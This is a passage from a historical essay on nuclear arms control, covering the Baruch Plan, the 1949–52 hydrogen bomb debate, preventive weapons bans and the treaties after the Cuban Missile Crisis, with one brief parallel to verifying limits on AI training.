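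Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov watched the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. Criticising Baruch while presenting a coherent alternative served that purpose whether or not the talks led to an agreement.

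Gromyko was blunter when he looked back forty years later. He was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, and as a diplomat he may never have heard Stalin discuss the matter frankly. But his account fits the fact that the Soviet programme never slowed during the talks. The second half of his remark leaves a little room for doubt, because if Stalin refused on the assumption that Truman would keep the bomb, a convincing American offer might have changed his mind. Stalin would still have had to believe the offer, and then stop work on his own bomb while the Americans had theirs.

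### The least that one side needs and the most that the other can bear

Zaidi and Dafoe think that the two governments might have failed to agree on a treaty even if both had sincerely wanted one. Their reason is the transparency–security trade-off, which they credit Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman with developing in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Access that reassures one side can also help it plan an attack, so a deal is possible only if some level of access would reassure that side and still leave the other secure.

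An example with invented numbers shows how this can rule out an agreement. Suppose the Soviet Union has 100 sites where it could hide a bomb plant, and a hidden plant is equally likely to be at any of them. Inspectors will find the plant if they are allowed to visit the right site. Washington will sign only if the chance of finding it is at least 80 percent, so it needs access to at least 80 sites. Moscow fears that the Americans will use the visits to choose targets, and believes its defences could survive an attack only if the Americans have seen no more than 50 sites. No number of sites is acceptable to both, even if each would keep the treaty and prefers it to an arms race.

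The gap would close if Washington needed less access. Suppose that instruments outside the Soviet Union had a 70 percent chance of detecting the plant. Inspectors would then have to catch only a third of the cases the instruments missed to raise the overall chance to 80 percent. Visits to 34 sites would be enough, and Moscow could allow up to 50. Satellites later did some of this work, but none existed in 1946.

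The gap would also close if Moscow could tolerate more access, perhaps because the Americans had already destroyed their bombs and could do less with a list of targets. Gromyko proposed this order. It would have made inspection safer for the Soviet Union, but the United States would have had to disarm before it knew what inspectors would find. A concession on either stages or inspection could therefore make the other harder to settle.

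The Soviet fear of attack was reasonable. American planners in the late 1940s knew so little about Soviet sites that they struggled to choose targets, and a thorough survey of mines and plants would have helped them. Some prominent people were openly calling for an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe name the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The political scientist James Burnham recommended subverting the Soviet state and, if that failed, bombing its military targets. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Even Bertrand Russell, a pacifist for much of his life, wanted Washington to threaten war, and someone who heard him speak remembered him arguing for a nuclear attack before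 the Soviets had a bomb.

Secrecy also hid weakness on both sides. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who thought the Soviet leadership worried less about exposing its police state than about showing how badly the war had damaged the country. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and revealing this would have reduced whatever influence the bomb gave it.

The consultants had tried to avoid the trade-off, without using the term. International ownership was supposed to reduce inspection, because the mere existence of a plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation. But it required foreigners to run mines and factories inside the Soviet Union, and inspectors would still have to search the rest of the country for hidden ones. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Acheson had foreseen that Moscow would also refuse a plan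 that relied mainly on inspection.

The Baruch Plan's scope mattered less to its failure than how much each government had to reveal, and how much it had to give up before it could see what the other was doing. On the step-by-step reading, the plan failed because it was so sweeping. But Gromyko's proposal was much narrower, with no world authority or international ownership, and it was just as unacceptable to the United States as Baruch's was to the Soviet Union. Even a modest ban on atomic bombs would have needed nearly as much searching for secret plants as an ambitious scheme.

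### Would better terms have produced a deal?

Several historians have blamed the American terms. Zaidi and Dafoe draw heavily on Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* for their account of how Baruch made the consultants' plan more hawkish and would accept only a deal that required little sacrifice from the United States. Shane Maddock goes further and thinks Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Barton Bernstein also faults the scientists, who were the people best able to criticise the American plan for international control but in 1946 put far more energy into the domestic fight over civilian control of atomic energy.

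Wu provides some of the best evidence for this view. She finds that Acheson's committee and the consultants concentrated on making control effective, treated its acceptability as secondary, and said very little about what the Soviet Union would need in order to accept a plan. She also reports an argument that the Soviet Union might have become somewhat more willing to accept foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Yet she does not think better diplomacy would have been enough, because a workable system needed concessions from both sides that went beyond anything governments had traditionally been willing to make.

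Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and so call the failure overdetermined. Besides the trade-off and the problem of stages, they point to weak support in Washington, where many officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected to stay ahead in any arms race. They also cite Stalin's lack of interest, the quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran, and muddled policymaking. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policy would have changed the result.

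"Overdetermined" may be slightly too strong, because these obstacles were not independent. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves say that the strategic problems helped cause the confusion and the lack of support. If several obstacles had a common cause, one change could have weakened them all. Stalin is the obvious candidate, since he decided on the crash programme, opposed foreign inspectors and directed the policy in Eastern Europe that alarmed Washington. The smallest change on Zaidi and Dafoe's list of distant counterfactuals is Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, which the historian Vladislav Zubok suggested as a possible turning point. But his successors would still have faced the war damage, the American monopoly and an American plan with no date for ending bomb production.

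The other possibilities on the list would have required much larger changes. If the two powers had been equal in both conventional and nuclear forces, they could have made matching cuts and argued less about who went first. But in 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union had the bigger army. For their interests to conflict less in Europe and Asia, the Soviet Union would have had to be less expansionist or the United States more tolerant. Leaders who worried far more about the long-term dangers of an arms race might have accepted greater risks to avoid one. Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race, and most American officials were not looking more than about ten years ahead.

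Zaidi and Dafoe think that coercion, in the form of an American attack, could have become a realistic option if Washington had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where its plants were. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, a public tired of war and too few troops to defeat the Soviet Union. They roughly estimate that a general war would have killed millions of Soviet people and left much of Europe under Soviet occupation for at least a year. A successful attack might have delayed the Soviet bomb, but it would hardly count as international control.

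A better American offer is easier to imagine than any of these. The veto clause was largely Baruch's doing, and Acheson and Lilienthal would gladly have left it out, so a different negotiator might have been enough to remove it. A date for ending bomb production is harder to imagine, because Acheson's committee had considered the question and left it open, and Truman did not want to give up the bomb early. Under Levy's rule for counterfactuals, the historian would have to change what these men believed as well as what they did. The Senate would also have had to approve the treaty, and many senators were anxious about atomic secrets after the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada early in 1946.

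Even with both changes, Stalin would have had to accept foreign inspectors across his country and stop work on a bomb he badly wanted. The evidence from Moscow makes that very unlikely, so the plan would most probably still have failed, though on fairer terms.

Dropping the veto clause might have been worthwhile even if the plan had still failed. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, complained that the clause let the Soviet Union reject the plan "for the wrong reason". Without it, Soviet delegates would have had to defend their position on inspection, the issue on which Skobel'tsyn thought them weakest. They did sometimes make concessions, as in 1947, after Baruch had left, when they proposed that the control body take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans would have given up little by asking what that meant, and Bechhoefer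 thought they should have, since it would have moved the argument from the veto to the powers of the control body, a much less sensitive subject.

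## Bans on weapons not yet built: the hydrogen bomb, space weapons and others

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly and started an argument in Washington about a weapon that did not yet exist, the hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the "Super". They had known for years that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and so set off a far larger explosion. Unlike the Baruch Plan, a ban on the Super would have come before anyone could build one, so it is a fairer test of the early-treaty reading.

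### The scientists' advice in October 1949

On 5 October Lewis Strauss urged his colleagues on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons, to pursue the hydrogen bomb on the scale of the wartime bomb project. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for the same thing. The commission asked its scientific panel, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, for advice.

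The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The bomb would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and designers could make it more powerful still by adding deuterium, which was cheap. Because it would devastate hundreds of square miles, nobody could use it on a military target without killing vast numbers of civilians. None of the eight members present supported a high-priority programme to develop it.

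They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that in the same report they called for more atomic bombs for battlefield use and for studies of how to produce more bomb material. They also backed "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient.

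They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. They hoped this would set an example, and argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet answer. Fermi testified in 1954 that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

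### Checking a ban by sampling fallout

Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test "by available physical means". An explosion in the open air throws radioactive debris high into the atmosphere, and winds carry it across borders within days. Aircraft collect the dust on filter papers, and chemists measure the isotopes in it. Some isotopes decay much faster than others, so their proportions give the date of the explosion. For example, if the ratio of an isotope with a half-life of 13 days to one that lasts for years has fallen by half, the bomb went off about 13 days earlier.

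The debris also contains clues to the bomb's design. Fusion releases very fast neutrons that turn ordinary uranium into uranium-237, which a plain atomic bomb makes in much smaller amounts. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test, which had taken place five days earlier.

Detecting tests from a distance avoided most of the trade-off between transparency and security that had hindered inspection in 1946. A country that collects dust over the Pacific can learn that a bomb has exploded and something about how it worked, but very little about where to attack.

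A test ban could prevent the hydrogen bomb only if nobody could develop it without testing. The General Advisory Committee believed testing was necessary, because only a full test would show whether a design worked, and a country might need many tests. Under a ban, either side could still have designed bombs on paper and prepared a test for the day it left the agreement. Negotiators would also have had to decide whether to allow boosted bombs, which the Americans planned to test in 1951.

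### Truman's decision

McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described the decision in The New York Review of Books. The five commissioners split three to two against the Super. Truman then asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. Truman told Acheson on 19 January that their argument made good sense.

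The three advisers met Truman on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When they nodded, he said the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Almost all of the debate had been secret, and even George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had.

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between two options, building the hydrogen bomb or renouncing it unilaterally. But nobody offered him a third, a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests that each side could verify from outside the other's territory. Bundy thinks Fermi and Rabi were one discussion away from proposing such a ban, but they did not press the idea and no official asked them to develop it.

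The failure of the Baruch Plan was part of the reason. The Soviet rejection had hurt Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, and Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any proposal less binding than the American plan of 1946 would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. This gives some support to the step-by-step reading, because the sweeping plan was still official policy three years after it had failed, which made a smaller and more practical plan harder to propose.

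### The attempt to postpone the first test

The scientists did not have a workable design until March 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one. The United States scheduled its first full test for 1 November 1952. In April 1952 Acheson appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Vannevar Bush among its five members. Bundy was its secretary, so he had taken part in the cause he later wrote about.

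In May the Panel agreed to propose postponing the test, and Bush took the idea to Acheson. Bush objected to a test days before a presidential election, since the next president would inherit its consequences. But his main concern was that the test would destroy the best chance of a mutual ban. The Panel argued that the test would prove to Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible and push them to work harder, and that its fallout might help them work out the design. The Panel also thought hydrogen bombs would help the Soviet Union more than the United States, because America and its allies had more large cities to hit and the Soviet Union could get more explosive power from its limited supply of bomb material.

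The main opponent was Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor, who had sat in on the Panel's meeting of 6 May, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). Nitze expected the Soviet Union to use a ban to catch up and then break it with a test of its own. He also doubted that the United States could always detect tests from outside the Soviet Union, and thought Moscow would never admit inspectors if the United States could not. He hoped instead that an American lead in hydrogen bombs might frighten the Soviet government into a disarmament agreement.

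In October Acheson and Robert Lovett, the new Secretary of Defense, quickly dismissed the Panel's report, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal. The test went ahead on schedule. It released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and destroyed the island where it took place. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

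### Was it a missed chance?

Bundy believed the two governments may have missed a great opportunity. He kept this view in a later book, where he called the Fermi–Rabi proposal the "neglected alternative", according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Barton Bernstein reconstructed the 1952 episode in *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), whose subtitle asks whether it was a missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb.

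York compared the tests that each country carried out and concluded that the United States could have done nothing about the hydrogen bomb until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still have caught up in time. Its large stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. The test record supports him, since in November 1952 the United States exploded an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet device of August 1953. Bundy accepts the technical argument but thinks that no president could have survived politically if he had unilaterally renounced the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had then appeared to take the lead.

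That objection is weaker against a mutual ban, particularly in 1950. Theoretical work could have continued under such a ban, and the United States had no workable design until the following year. Truman could have made the offer, waited several months for an answer and lost very little. By Levy's standard, making the offer would also have been a fairly small change to history, because Truman had never considered and rejected the idea. The change would have been larger by 1952, because Acheson and Lovett had considered the postponement and rejected it.

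It is harder to believe that Stalin would have accepted. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 and later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria from building the weapon. He thought they would have seen any American move to abandon or suspend work as a trick, or as a sign of stupidity or weakness. Sakharov was not close enough to Stalin to know this directly, and he was writing decades later. But Bundy, who wanted to find a missed chance, also found no sign of Soviet hesitation.

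Stalin would have given up less under a test ban than under the earlier plans, because he would have kept his atomic bombs and neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have had the hydrogen bomb. He could also have checked American compliance to some extent with his own instruments, though Soviet equipment for collecting and analysing test debris was still poor in 1952.

Even so, a ban would have preserved a large American lead in atomic bombs, and the hydrogen bomb was a way for the Soviet Union to overcome it. The Panel used this as an argument for a ban, but it was equally a reason for Moscow to refuse one. A ban was worth proposing because the United States would have lost so little by trying, but the proposal would probably have failed.

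### A larger sample of attempts

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth assembled a wider set of cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their table has 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They rate 25 as successful or generally successful, four as partly successful and six as failures. Another six were short-lived or eventually collapsed, and nobody knows whether armies obeyed the three oldest.

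These figures make arms control look easier than it is, because nearly all the entries are rules that governments adopted or at least observed. The table leaves out most proposals that never became agreements, including the Baruch Plan and the Fermi–Rabi pledge. It is therefore more useful for judging which rules last than for estimating how likely a proposed rule is to be adopted.

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), divide the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Governments are more likely to want a limit if a weapon has little military value, or if they consider it especially cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising. A limit is more feasible if the rule is clear, armed forces can obey it, other countries can check compliance and only a few countries need to agree. Whether the agreement is legally binding matters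 little. Governments comply mostly because they fear that if they break the limit, their rivals will too.

A ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have met the conditions for feasibility unusually well. The rule would have been fairly simple, fallout would have exposed most violations, only two countries needed to agree at first, and the weapon was horrifying. The obstacle was that both governments valued having the bomb or feared being without it.

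### Early bans that governments accepted

Lamberth and Scharre list seven successful preventive rules, covering blinding lasers, biological weapons, the use of the environment as a weapon, nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed, and military bases in Antarctica and on the moon. The table shows four of the agreements that established them.

| Agreement | What it bans | What governments could still use | How others can check | CNAS rating |
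|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the moon | Missiles on land and in submarines | Own observation; visits to sites on the moon | Successful |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast | Missiles in submarines | Own observation | Successful |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making and stockpiling biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, for the countries that had them | No routine inspections; complaints to the UN Security Council | Generally successful, with exceptions |
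| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Lasers that dazzle; ordinary weapons | No formal inspections | Successful |

The seabed talks ran into the same trade-off as the talks of 1946, but this time the Americans objected. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military installations on the ocean floor and open them to inspection. The United States had listening devices there to track submarines and did not want Soviet inspectors near them. They settled on a ban covering only weapons of mass destruction, which each country would check for itself. A nuclear base on the seabed would be large and hard to hide, and a submarine could do the same job while moving.

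Orbiting bombs offered little that missiles did not, but Soviet engineers still built a missile that could send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. Because they tested it without nuclear warheads, the Soviet Union could claim to be complying with the treaty. The ban may become harder to maintain as satellites become more important in war. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied.

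The Biological Weapons Convention was not strictly preventive, because the United States had produced and stored such weapons until President Nixon renounced them in 1969. It is also the most worrying of the four, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded a secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, finally admitted that the programme had existed.

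CNAS's rating of the Biological Weapons Convention, "generally successful", is fair for most countries but too generous as a judgment of how well the treaty restrained the superpowers. The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale for about twenty years. Such cheating is hard to detect because a laboratory growing anthrax can look much like one making vaccines, and it releases nothing like the debris from a nuclear test, which other countries can reliably collect from abroad.

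### Early rules that failed

Governments also made rules for poison gas and air attack before either was important in war. At The Hague in 1899, they banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from canisters, a method the ban did not cover, and both sides then used gas for the rest of the war. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas more broadly. In the Second World War, armies largely avoided using gas against enemies who could retaliate with it, though Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale.

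The delegates of 1899 also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but the ban was short-lived. In 1907 they prohibited the bombardment of "undefended" cities. They did not foresee that defences would do little to stop bombers. Britain and Germany tried to spare cities at the start of the Second World War. Then in August 1940 German crews bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler ordered the Blitz.

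These failures show a problem for advocates of preventive bans. People who have not seen a weapon in use have to guess how it will develop, so a detailed rule may not cover the version that armies end up using. Scharre and Lamberth think that early bans work better when they cover a weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol does, instead of its technical details. A complete ban also leaves less room for accidents and excuses than a rule about which targets are legitimate. But even a well-drafted ban on bombing might have failed, because governments increasingly believed that bombers could win wars.

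### Do bans hold only for weapons of little value?

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. Their best evidence is that governments have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering and are much more useful to them.

The explanation can easily become circular, because a weapon that nobody has used tends to look useless afterwards. It also has exceptions. Chemical weapons have some military value, if only because they force enemy troops to fight in masks and protective suits. The superpowers limited missiles and missile defences that they valued highly, but most of those agreements restricted numbers or types and left both countries with large arsenals. The Soviet biological programme is evidence that two governments can judge the same weapon very differently.

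Doubt about a weapon's value does not reliably make it easier to ban either. When Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899, many delegates expected them to be useful only for defending coasts, but the conference still voted the proposal down. Governments that do not know what a weapon can do may prefer to keep the option of building it.

A better explanation is that preventive bans hold when governments believe they can do without the weapon even if a rival cheats. They had missiles and submarines in place of bombs in orbit or on the seabed, and ordinary weapons in place of blinding lasers. The General Advisory Committee made this argument about the hydrogen bomb, saying that atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet one. York's later work suggests that the committee was right, at least for the first few years. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, and Truman followed their view.

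Acting early is therefore not enough to ban a technology that every side prizes. Governments would also have to be confident that they could catch a violation in time or cope with one they had missed. Secret AI training would be harder to detect than a hydrogen bomb test, which sends a radioactive cloud across borders. Whether a government could cope with a missed violation depends largely on whether it could still defend itself after falling behind. A ban would be easier if governments came to doubt that anyone could control the most powerful systems, because a weapon is worth much less to an owner who cannot control it.

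## The limited agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile bases that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the bases and invade. Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead, and on the thirteenth day of the crisis Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to take the missiles home. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

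In the ten years after the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of nuclear agreements, all far narrower than the Baruch Plan. The crisis explains some of these agreements much better than others, and both countries were already well into the arms race when they signed them. People who favour the step-by-step reading nonetheless treat the agreements as proof that a shared fright can lead to agreement after a grand scheme has failed.

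### What the agreements limited

| Agreement | What it did | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow | All weapons |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests; the size of arsenals |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Barred members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them | Existing arsenals; civilian production of nuclear fuel |
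| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Limited each side to two missile defence sites | Offensive weapons |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years | Warheads, bombers and improvements in accuracy |

The hotline has the clearest connection to the missile crisis, when diplomatic messages took hours to arrive and Khrushchev had some of his read out on Moscow radio to save time.

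The 1972 limits on missile defences and on launchers were linked. A country that could shoot down most of the missiles fired back at it might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. By giving up nationwide defences, both governments accepted mutual vulnerability. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), the Soviet Union could keep 1,618 launchers on land and the United States about 1,050. The Soviet Union could also have up to 950 on submarines and the United States up to 710, if they dismantled older launchers.

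The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the best record. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at a philanthropic fund, wrote in Asterisk that the early treaty was more of a signal than a barrier. France, China, India, Israel and several others stayed out, and inspectors checked only what governments declared. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only to buyers that accepted inspections. After a secret Iraqi weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the inspection agency drew up stricter rules, which about 140 countries have accepted.

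This is how the step-by-step approach is supposed to work, with governments adopting a weak rule and strengthening it after each scare. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also a preventive ban for nearly every country that signed it, because those countries gave up a weapon they had never built. Advocates of early treaties can therefore cite it as an example as well.

### From a complete test ban to a partial one

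The test ban treaty of 1963 was a substitute for the ban on all nuclear tests that American, British and Soviet negotiators had been seeking since 1958. The difficulty was detecting underground explosions, which release little or no fallout and, if small, can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to investigate tremors that the instruments could not identify.

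The two governments then argued for years about how many visits to allow. The table draws on TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), and a press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Date | American position, inspections a year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
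| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4, as a lump sum of 30 over seven years | Hints that it may withdraw its offer |
| July 1963 | Gives up on a complete ban | None |

A misunderstanding over the number of inspections made matters worse. Late in 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy agreeing to two to four inspections, which he believed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to accept. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the official American record of the talks, no interpreter had been present.

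Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that three and seven were both political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist. Some arithmetic supports this. Washington's original figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unexplained tremors, which implies about 100 a year. Suppose five of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors picked sites at random. Seven visits would have had a 31 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits a 14 percent chance. If better instruments had cut the unexplained tremors to 30, still including the five tests, three visits would have had a 43 percent chance.

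In practice inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so their odds would have been better than this. But the example shows that the number of unexplained tremors mattered more than the difference between three visits and seven. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that U.S. Air Force analysts badly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet delegates correctly objected at the time, but the work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

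Khrushchev objected because he thought that inspectors would be spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His objection also had little to do with seismology. It again reflected the transparency–security trade-off, even though inspectors would have visited only a few small areas each year.

One more concession from each side would probably not have produced a complete ban, even though Kennedy was privately willing to go down to six inspections, or even five. The two sides had not agreed on how inspectors would work, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing in order to stay ahead. If the Chiefs had testified against a treaty, the Senate would have rejected it. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, that he would allow no inspections at all. The Office of the Historian's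 *Editorial Note* records that the envoys did not argue. They proposed a treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans, where each country could detect tests for itself, and described it as a first step towards a full ban.

Governments signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, 33 years after the 1963 treaty, and it has still not come into force. In the meantime the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than a thousand underground tests. The Joint Chiefs had made continued testing a condition of their support for the 1963 treaty, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both countries develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The treaty protected the public from fallout, but this may have weakened the pressure for a complete ban, because fallout was what had alarmed most people about testing.

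### Did danger teach the two governments to cooperate?

The political scientist Joseph Nye developed the best-known version of the claim that it did. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, found different degrees of learning on five subjects: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the kinds of forces each side built. In this sense, a government learns when new knowledge changes its view of its interests.

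Nye argued in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011) that governments learn in jumps, because a crisis gives a large organisation a vivid story that helps it organise many separate experiences. In the Cuban crisis, for example, Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to war, and both concluded that they needed to cooperate.

But Nye does not claim that governments need a crisis in order to learn. Khrushchev recalled that when he became party leader in 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons". Churchill drew a similar conclusion about the hydrogen bomb in 1955. The two sides reached these views separately, years before they negotiated anything. Nye adds that rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time can learn to cooperate through repeated small bargains.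 The step-by-step reading is the stronger claim that the shared danger has to come first.

There is good evidence that the crisis affected both leaders. As it ended, Kennedy wrote that "as we step back from danger" the two countries might make real progress on arms control. In December Khrushchev wrote that, with Cuba settled, nuclear testing was a far simpler question. *Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, compared learning with other explanations for Khrushchev's behaviour, including the nuclear balance, the quarrel with China and Soviet domestic politics. It concluded that the crisis had led Khrushchev to reconsider his beliefs.

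It is less clear that Kennedy and Khrushchev learned the same thing. Cameron, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, thinks that failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation was no longer worth pursuing. The winner of a crisis has no reason to draw that lesson, since his tactics worked. In November 1962 Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the United States had got its way over Cuba because its forces were superior, and that the West should therefore strengthen them. He was reassuring a nervous ally, so this may not have been his whole opinion, but it is some evidence that the two sides could draw different conclusions from the same crisis.

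The dates also make the missile crisis look less decisive. The United States and Britain had offered a test ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the oceans on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis began. The 1963 treaty was the same draft with two changes. Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban for eight months after the crisis and accepted the idea only on 2 July 1963, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

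By then Khrushchev's dispute with China was public. Harriman cabled from Moscow that Khrushchev was most concerned about his struggle with the Chinese communists, and wanted to isolate them as the one government refusing to stop tests that frightened poorer countries. Kennedy also wanted to put pressure on China, because it was close to building a bomb. The Cuban crisis and the quarrel with China were partly connected, since Chinese leaders had attacked Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba. The crisis probably brought the treaty forward, but without the quarrel Khrushchev might have held out longer for a complete ban without inspectors.

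### Other reasons the agreements became possible

Stalin died in March 1953. His successors were calling for a test ban by the middle of the decade, and in March 1958 they stopped testing without waiting for the Americans. Stalin's death may well have been necessary for a treaty, though it cannot explain why one took ten more years. If it was necessary, the failure of 1946 was due in large part to Stalin, and is weaker evidence that sweeping treaties fail or that rivals must be frightened before they will negotiate.

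Public alarm over fallout explains the form of the 1963 treaty better than the missile crisis does. In 1954 the Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, almost twice what its designers expected. Dangerous fallout covered about 5,000 square miles and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Protests spread around the world. President Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The treaty banned the kinds of test that spread fallout but allowed underground tests, which mostly did not. Nye himself says it could be considered largely an environmental treaty.

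Bravo was a warning that governments eventually acted on, so it supports part of the step-by-step reading. But it was a very different warning from the Cuban crisis. It killed few people at the time, brought nobody to the edge of war, and influenced governments through newspapers and voters.

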